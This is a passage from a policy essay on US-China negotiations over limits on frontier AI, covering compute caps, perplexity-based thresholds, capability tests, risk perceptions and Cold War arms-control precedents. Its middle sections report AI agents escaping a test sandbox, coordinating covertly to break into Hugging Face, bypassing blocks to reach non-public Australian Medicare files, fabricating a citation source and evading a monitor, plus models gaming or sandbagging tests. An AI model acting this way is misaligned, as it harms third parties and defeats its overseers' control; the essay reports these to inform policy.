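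Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to excuse different degrees of autonomy. The Shenzhen understanding has no such definition. Brookings (2025) recounts that experts in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 found early on that they had no common vocabulary. They responded with Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which consists of parallel American and Chinese glossaries. Each team can now see what the other means by a term, though they have not had to agree on one meaning.

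Governments have held wider talks at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human action. Both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. In mid-2026 Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now but noted broad agreement that humans must keep control over the use of force, the South China Morning Post reported.

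Any rule would have to define the weapons it covers, and governments prefer definitions that exclude their own. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal systems that, among other things, work without human control throughout, cannot be stopped once started, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such weapons, so a ban would restrict little. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders to decide what is appropriate. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) concentrates on autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions, a category that includes weapons armies do want. Even with a good definition, a drone that waits for an operator's approval may need only a software update to act without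 it.

### Training compute

A limit on compute would forbid any training run above a set number of calculations. Engineers can estimate that number quite well with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × fragments of text

Training a model with one trillion weights on 15 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations. Legislators already use thresholds of this size to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and a 2025 California law sets one at 10²⁶.

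A cap on the number of calculations used in training is attractive because it sets a numerical limit, and because the calculations need chips and electricity at a physical site that somebody might monitor. The obvious way around it is to get more ability from fewer calculations. In early December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), these included models that advanced the frontier. A treaty that capped training at 10²⁶ operations would not have restricted most of the Claude models released that year.

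*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most laws on frontier models were based on the assumption that ability comes from more pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were starting to gain ability by letting models reason for longer when they answer, and a cap on training does not limit gains made this way. A developer could also distil a stronger model into a cheaper one.

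Negotiators could respond by lowering the cap on compute, but they would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved, and each reduction would restrict more harmless work. Compute is probably more useful for deciding which models to examine closely than as the thing to ban.

### Measured ability

Limiting ability itself would be more direct. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*. They said developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and that the test for passing the first should be whether people can monitor what the model does. They addressed other companies, but two governments could adopt the same design. Their main measure was perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward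 eight days earlier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that, their geometric mean, is 1/4. Perplexity is one divided by this mean, so it is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Developers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which is about 1.39 in the example. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the words, where *p* is the probability the model gave each word, and training aims to reduce it.

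On OpenAI's main test, a body of the company's own computer code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these scores are natural logarithms, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to going from about 2.7 equally likely choices to about 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that this uncertainty is a reason to use the measure, since tests for known dangers can't detect unknown ones.

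Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

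| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the industry had set its limit at a loss of 0.89, that limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

Kaplan also warned that the measure would be easy to game. A developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and shift its remaining effort to reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. A developer could probably also make a strong model look weak by leaving the kind of text used in the test out of its training data. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even honest scores are hard to compare, because companies divide text into fragments differently and test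 on different material.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses gains outside pretraining and varies between companies. Anthropic and Pachocki disagree mainly about how much these limitations matter, and the record supports each of them in a different period. Between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, OpenAI's loss hardly moved while its models improved enormously. During 2026, loss fell steeply, and the leap in mathematics came with it. Loss would therefore have been a nearly useless basis for a limit in the earlier period, but a fairly informative one in 2026.

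Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, direct measurement of how well they evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the company, and a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. American companies might accept all of these from each other, but OpenAI seems much less likely to let an auditor from Beijing work inside the company.

### Particular dangerous abilities

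Governments could instead forbid only the abilities they fear most, such as taking over a well-defended network unaided or guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. They would set the limit for each danger using tests and a threshold score. This has the advantage of naming the harm the treaty is meant to prevent.

A developer could get around the ban by submitting a weakened version of a model, or by training the model to fail the test and restoring the ability afterwards. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a tendency that Pachocki expects to grow. Even an accurate result can become outdated if someone later gives the model better tools.

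A deeper problem is dual use, which the Biological Weapons Convention also faced. The ability to find flaws in software helps both the engineers who repair them and the attackers who exploit them, so banning it would deprive defenders of it too. This would push negotiators back towards limits based on purpose, or towards rules on who may hold a model with this ability.

American experts disagree about whether the current talks should attempt any of this. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo would settle for a crisis mechanism with red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals are too ambitious for the next phase. On the Chinese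 side, Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* also calls for red lines that both countries recognise, but suggests that experts first rank the risks.

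## Whether both governments see a common danger

Ranking the risks first, as Xiao advises, would show whether the two governments fear the same things. People who expect an agreement usually assume that the governments do. Greminger (2026) argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* that no responsible country wants a catastrophe, and that a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate. Greminger, who runs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points out that states with very different world views have worked together on the ozone layer, infectious disease and nuclear proliferation.

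The argument depends on four claims:

1. Some AI risks fall on both countries, whoever causes them.
2. Both governments believe this.
3. Both believe it strongly enough to give something up.
4. Neither can remove the risk alone.

Governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in a common danger could in principle produce a treaty. But that belief would have to last through years of negotiation, and officials who doubted the danger would have plenty of time to object.

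### Who would suffer

"AI risk" covers at least three dangers, which Sullivan distinguishes. A model might escape its makers' control, terrorists or criminals might misuse one, or military software might start or widen a war by mistake. These dangers would not all affect the two countries equally.

Most of the new evidence concerns loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. Researchers relaxed the models' safety restrictions for the test but gave them no direct internet access. The agents used a flaw to get out anyway. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, might hold material about the test, and they broke into its servers. About 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to Prasad, in *AI Is Advancing Fast, But Can Humans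 Still Control It?*

An OpenAI agent breached the Australian government's Medicare portal while looking up public spending on medicines, again as part of an internal test. The agent kept running into blocks on the statistics site. On 18 June it got around them and reached files that were not public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. The company noticed in August. On 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, it emailed a public mailbox that Australian staff checked once a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI told the Australians it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts".

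Six days after that email, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a set of rules for disclosing cases in which a model pursues something its makers did not intend. The company published six new cases with it. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and tried to cite it. Fortune counted 19 published cases by mid-October. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents, so the problem is not limited to American companies.

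None of this is known to have harmed China, and the agents were mostly cheating on tests or taking forbidden shortcuts. Predicting a machine that endangers two great powers from these incidents is a long extrapolation, and some prominent researchers reject it. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect AI to take over are projecting human behaviour onto machines. The incidents do support the narrower claim that an agent can enter a foreign government's system without anyone telling it to, and that its maker may not notice for weeks.

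The danger may also become harder to notice. Companies commonly use one model to monitor the commands and written reasoning of another as it works. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, examined whether this still works. Its 2 December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many of the properties that monitoring relies on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

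One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. In another test, researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, a simulated isolated environment, while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

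These results show what models can do when instructed, not how often they do it unprompted. Even with its safeguards switched off, the tested version of Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of the runs. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The findings still matter for the incident channel, which is no help if a company fails to notice its runaway agent.

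Misuse by third parties is easier to imagine, since it doesn't require AI to behave in new ways. Sullivan lists cyberattacks on infrastructure, new bioweapons, disinformation and armed drones. But attackers choose their targets, so they may threaten one country more than the other. Anthropic has disclosed that people in northern Yemen tried to use Claude for work on advanced missiles. The Houthi movement, which controls that area, has fired missiles at American warships, and in 2024 it reportedly promised Chinese ships safe passage. The disclosure would probably alarm officials in Washington more than those in Beijing. An engineered virus is the clearest exception, because nobody can aim an epidemic at one country.

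Of the three dangers, the United States and China share accidental escalation most evenly, because a war between them would involve both. The danger grows as both militaries use AI to speed up decisions, a risk that the Minab strike illustrated. However, the evidence is weak. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. He wants experts to develop them "before paying a terrible price".

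### What Chinese officials fear

Xi Jinping repeated a standard Chinese phrase when he called for human control of AI at the September summit. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, had used nearly the same words at the UN Security Council a year earlier, according to CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*, and had also warned about terrorist groups and criminal networks. The phrase commits China to little, but its leaders have used it consistently.

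State Security Minister Chen Yixin gave more detail in an article published on 13 September in the magazine of China's internet regulator. His main fear was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, bots and machine-written text to spread political rumours and divide society. He also feared that foreign spies would use AI to gather secrets, that attackers would use it to find software flaws, and that countries ahead in AI would impose technology controls in the name of security. According to Bloomberg's report on the article, published in The Business Times as *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, Chen sees risk mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

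Much of what Chen fears is other people using AI against China. Americans could not share some of these fears. An American chatbot that answers questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings threatens "ideological security" as Chen uses the term, but few people in Washington would want to stop it from answering. Chen also treats AI as a competition China must win. In Cowhig's translation of the article (2026), Chen calls AI the main arena of global technological competition, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline.

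On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning about loss of control over AI under the byline Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that it might threaten human survival. It added that no single country could cope with such risks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet.

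That warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, which also attacks export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. A follow-up published on the journal's website on 27 November did not repeat the point about human survival. It recommended starting cooperation in less sensitive fields, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Such projects would be useful, but they would not help stop an agent that had escaped from a laboratory.

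Chinese writers also use the danger as an argument against the United States. After the Hugging Face attack, Zhong Yan (2026) wrote on the *Qiushi* website that AI running out of control had become a real risk, and blamed American policy for leaving development to the market and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong may well believe both points, and a government can take a danger seriously while also using it to criticize its rival.

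The foreign ministry seemed to take the opposite line on 14 September, when its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remark as a response to American executives who wanted to slow AI down. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) adds that a reporter had asked Guo about an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and called for keeping advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

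Guo was therefore probably objecting to American containment more than to the idea that AI is dangerous, especially since Chen had published his own warnings the day before. It is less clear whether Beijing would accept a slowdown without the chip restrictions, and Trump has given two incompatible accounts of China's position. On the morning of the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to The Tribune's *Super Intelligence will be a big topic*. After the talks, he said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, according to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*.

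### What American officials fear

Trump's view of the danger changed during the autumn. In July he had said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy", the Associated Press reported. In Ireland that month he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On 24 September he dismissed the need for new rules, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice).

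He sounded less dismissive in November. According to Reuters, he said early in the month, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "We have to be careful." In the same speech he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

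Trump went from denying a danger to admitting one that he thinks Americans can manage, but he did not describe it as one that China shares. The threat he mentions most often is losing to China. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would do little to reduce that threat beyond preserving the existing gap between them.

Bessent comes closer to the common-danger argument, since he treats the race and the Shenzhen rule on human control as separate questions. In his New York speech on 10 November he spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times. The position is coherent, and Soviet and American negotiators worked from a similar one for decades. But it works only for limits that do not affect who is ahead, such as a rule about nuclear launch, so it does not extend to a cap on how capable models may become.

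Trump can also dismiss Bessent, his Treasury secretary, at any time. In late September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, which contradicted the purpose of the dialogue Bessent leads. Chinese negotiators must therefore guess which of the two speaks for the United States.

### What it would cost to show belief

A leader can speak about human control without giving anything up, so speeches are weak evidence of belief. Stronger evidence would be an action that a government would take only if it thought the danger was real. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests for about eighteen months while the United States continued testing. The halt required a sacrifice from the Soviet military, but American officials dismissed it as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had tested heavily just before it began.

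A government that feared AI could keep a model out of a military system even if its generals wanted to use it. It could tell its rival about an embarrassing loss of control before the rival found out. Washington could make American companies delay a more capable model, and Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of one. There is no public sign that either government has done any of these things out of fear of AI.

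The clearest test so far came in September, when leading AI companies asked to go slower and Trump declined. Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and asked other companies to join. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that he was slowing his own company's work, and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. The companies had commercial reasons of their own, since rules can also burden smaller competitors, but their request would still have made it unusually easy for a president to agree.

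The American government took smaller steps. On 29 September, Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Yadav reports in *'Xi will take every data centre we don't want'* that Trump, after meeting the heads of AI companies, told reporters the technology was "going to be very, very safe" and the United States was "leading by a lot". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

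This is hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is a hoax. However, the companies pay for it, and they may still build whatever they like. The accord would mean more if a bad audit report could delay a release, particularly of a model the Pentagon was waiting for.

China has regulated AI for longer and with more legal force than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and those whose services can sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen has called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. According to ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an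 AI system.

Chinese rules cost companies money and take up their time, so they are good evidence that Beijing fears something, though so far that has mostly been what chatbots might tell people. The planned standards could change this if they require developers to test whether a model resists shutdown or hides what it is doing, and to withhold it if it fails. Meanwhile, under its "AI Plus" programme, the government is pushing AI into factories, hospitals, schools and law enforcement.

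American companies already lose revenue because the United States restricts AI chip sales to China, a very large market. The restrictions show how seriously Washington takes the danger of a stronger China, but they don't show a fear of AI that the Chinese government could share. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Greminger's precedents do not settle the matter either. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer while chemical companies were developing substitutes for the gases that damaged it, but frontier models have no comparable substitute.

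### Whether one country could deal with it alone

Two governments that fear the same danger would still have little need to cooperate if each could protect itself alone. The United States could now do much on its own to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. American companies train most of the leading models, and American AI agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. Washington could require better isolation during tests, faster reporting and a delay for any model that monitors cannot follow, all without China's agreement.

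American regulation alone would not be enough for long. KPBS notes that Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and by some measures just as capable, and a Chinese agent could escape as easily as an American one. Amodei wants to keep chips from China but also accepts that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". As the American lead shrinks, American regulation can do less by itself, and the case for acting together grows stronger.

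Each government can reduce misuse on its own by repairing software, guarding laboratories that make DNA and watching known terrorist groups, but it cannot stop the other country's companies from supplying the model an attacker uses.

Acting alone helps a government least against accidental escalation. Even if the Pentagon kept a person in charge of every American weapon, a Chinese commander's software could still misidentify an exercise as an attack. The American precaution would reassure that commander only if he knew about it and believed it was real.

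## Whether a country that is ahead, or behind, would sign

Two governments can fear the same catastrophe and still fail to agree, because each wants better terms for itself. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, describes this as a tradeoff that Thomas Schelling identified. An agreement spares both rivals the burdens of competing, but they must still settle who gives up what, and a government that seems eager to sign encourages the other to demand more. The terms that the United States and China would accept depend on how far ahead the United States is and how long each country expects the lead to last.

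### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, so only the pattern matters. Suppose one of two countries will win the AI race, and winning is worth 100 points. Each country would lose 500 points in a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if they race and 2 percent if both hold back under an agreement that divides the 100 points between them.

If a country races, its expected gain is 100 times its chance of winning, minus 50 for the danger (a 10 percent chance of losing 500). If it signs, it can expect its share of the prize minus only 10, because the chance of losing 500 is 2 percent.

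| Leader's chance of winning | Leader races | Leader takes half | Laggard races | Laggard takes half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 − 50 = −30 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| 95% | 95 − 50 = 45 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 5 − 50 = −45 | 50 − 10 = 40 |

A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would accept an equal split, but one with a 95 percent chance would refuse. That leader would accept a 60-40 split, from which it would expect 50. The laggard would expect 30, compared with −45 without a deal. An agreement is therefore possible even when one country has a large lead, though probably not an equal one. A treaty could not hand out 60 percent of AI, but it could allow the United States bigger data centres than China, or set equal limits in return for a Chinese concession on trade.

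Both countries gain from signing because restraint cuts the danger by eight percentage points, which is worth 40 points to each. If both think racing adds no danger, that gain disappears. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning then wants at least 80 of the 100 points and the laggard wants at least 20, which leaves no joint gain to share and no reason to sign. A president who calls the danger a hoax and believes his country is far ahead is therefore consistent in refusing.

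All this assumes that the lead lasts until one country wins. Suppose the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning if the race ended today, but expects the other country to catch up before the race ends. Its chance of winning is then about 50 percent, so racing is worth zero to it and an equal split is worth 40.

The laggard may prefer to stall, especially if the leader insists on terms that match today's odds. Under a 95-5 split, the laggard's payoff would be −5. If it catches up first and then takes half, its payoff is 20, even if the extra racing has raised the chance of catastrophe from 2 percent to 6. When a lead is temporary, the leader therefore has a reason to sign quickly, while the laggard has a reason to wait. If the laggard cannot close the gap, it gains nothing by waiting, and the leader can largely set the terms.

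### Ferguson's case for signing early

Ferguson wants the two governments to sign while the United States is still ahead. He compares the present to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China must fear that the United States will use its advantage before it fades, and that China might therefore act first. An early agreement would benefit both countries by removing that fear. The United States would have to restrain itself first, because it is the country China fears.

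He is right that the United States is ahead, but the size of its lead is harder to determine. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single ability score. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the method estimates both how difficult each test is and how capable each model is, so a good score on a hard test is stronger evidence than the same score on an easy one. The blogger then placed Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, on Epoch's scale.

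The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, ran nine tests in five fields on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute compared Chinese open-weight models with older closed models at the frontier. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) has the newest figures, which are from late November.

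| Source | Period | How far Chinese models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| scaling01 | Summer 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| AI Security Institute, via NDTV | 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months, possibly 9 |

The estimates put the gap at roughly the same size but differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. The Decoder notes that CAISI finds it widening while independent measurements show it staying about the same, and suspects that the agency has a political agenda. The British figures show it narrowing.

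Most of these estimates measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A negotiator would rather know how long China will take to reach the current American level. The blogger put this at roughly nine months for Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April. Comparing public releases also understates the lead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds a guess of about two months for this delay.

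Other figures make the gap look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index reported in April that it had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead, according to Business Today (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. But a few percent in a score can take months to make up, and the size of the gap depends heavily on which tests are used. Kimi K3 trailed by only about a month and a half in July on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. By late November the best American model scored 65 on that index and the best Chinese one 47, Ahmed reports.

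The gap was also wider in cyber capabilities, the field that worries governments most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed 17 on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the agencies called their results preliminary.

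The American lead in chips is far larger. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites a comparison of production plans in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* puts Chinese production in 2026 at about 2 percent of the total for all American firms. Neither comparison includes the American chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

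Total compute is therefore less lopsided than chip production. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how ability has grown with compute in the past, the institute calculates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute thinks distillation makes up about half of that lead, which would leave a gap close to the one Epoch measures. Anthropic cites one study's estimate that the United States would have an eleven-fold advantage if it tightened its restrictions. Ferguson took the number from Anthropic but writes as if the advantage already existed.

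The model estimates support Ferguson's claim that the United States is ahead, but not his comparison with 1945. The Soviet Union had no atomic bomb during the four years of the American monopoly, whereas China has models about as good as those Americans were using in the spring. Ideas also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI, an academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

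The compute estimates are better evidence for a durable lead. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods, and that this will compound as models help build their successors. A lead of a given number of months is also a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the length of software task that a model can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates, then models seven months behind can complete tasks less than a third as long as the leader's, and models 24 months behind can complete tasks 1/64 as long.

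### The fear of preventive action and Taiwan

A government takes preventive action when it attacks or seizes something now because it expects to be weaker later. Ferguson thinks Xi could reasonably suspect the United States of planning such action, perhaps a huge cyberattack, and could decide to move first. Xi's obvious target would be Taiwan, because TSMC's chip factories are there.

Ferguson doesn't think this would require an invasion. Following the scholar Eyck Freymann, he suggests that China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. The Americans had used up many of their missiles in Iran. Ferguson also doubts old threats to destroy TSMC's factories if China took the island, since American companies depend on those factories.

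A desperate country might gamble. In the worked example, a country that is behind and has a 5 percent chance of winning expects −45 from the race, so it would prefer any gamble that it values above −45. Even idle factories might help China, because American companies would lose far more of their supply than Chinese companies would.

Ferguson shows that Xi could reason this way, but offers little evidence that Xi does. Ferguson quotes an article in which State Security Minister Chen Yixin called for research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets, but any security minister might ask for that. Since Ferguson wrote in June, Xi has visited Washington and hosted Trump in Shenzhen. These meetings don't rule out a crisis, but they hardly suggest that one was imminent.

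Chinese leaders may also expect to catch up, and McGuire thinks they do. If so, they have less reason to gamble on Taiwan or to sign early. Ferguson's argument is strongest if Xi believes that China will fall further behind.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States tried to get an agreement on atomic weapons while it was the only country that had them. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

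Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence. His treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Each government would punish violations on its own territory, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, and the Security Council never adopted it.

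The order of the steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories and give up its own bomb project while the Americans still had their bombs. Truman did not want to give those up until he was sure no other country could build them. He also kept building more, and tested two at Bikini Atoll in July while the delegates were negotiating. Soviet leaders distrusted an authority they expected the United States to dominate, and they did not want foreigners inspecting their industry.

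Stalin could also delay because the Soviet Union was building its own bomb. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and spies had given his scientists details of the American design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than most American analysts had expected. In terms of the example, the United States had a temporary lead and offered a deal that matched its current odds, and the Soviet Union stalled until it had caught up.

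Ferguson could fairly answer that Baruch asked for far more than a limit on a few dangerous models would require. He also praises Truman's self-restraint in those years and thinks China has more to fear from today's American leaders. But a government that fears the United States more will also find American promises harder to trust.

### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

Ferguson acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up. During the Cuban missile crisis, it had only a few dozen missiles on its own soil that could reach the United States, and the American force was several times larger. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers, which would have required inspections and kept the Soviet Union behind. By the time the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in 1969, the Soviet Union was about level in land-based missiles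 and still building more.

The talks led to two agreements in May 1972, known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and the other was a five-year freeze on missile launchers that allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 on land and the United States 1,054. American negotiators could accept the smaller number because the United States had more bombers and was fitting several warheads to each missile, neither of which the agreement restricted. Each country was ahead in something, so they could agree on unequal numbers. Many senators still disliked the result, and Congress asked that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers.

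In June 1967 President Johnson urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, but Kosygin saw no reason to give up a defensive weapon. Two years later the US Senate narrowly approved a missile defence system called Safeguard. The Soviet Union already had interceptors around Moscow, but American technology was better, and Soviet negotiators became more interested in limiting defences than in limiting offensive missiles. Many historians think this was partly because the Soviets feared falling behind.

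SALT I therefore gives Ferguson some support. The Soviet Union held off when it expected to catch up and bargained when it expected to fall further behind. A country that is behind may care more about whether the gap is growing than about how large it is. The American lead in models is roughly steady and the lead in chips appears to be growing, so Chinese officials could read the trend either way.

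### Whether restraint should begin in Washington

Truman's record is an awkward precedent for Ferguson's demand that the United States restrain itself first. Truman did not attack the Soviet Union during the American nuclear monopoly, but the American stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to well over a hundred in 1949. The equivalent today would be for the United States to promise not to use its AI models against China while continuing to improve them.

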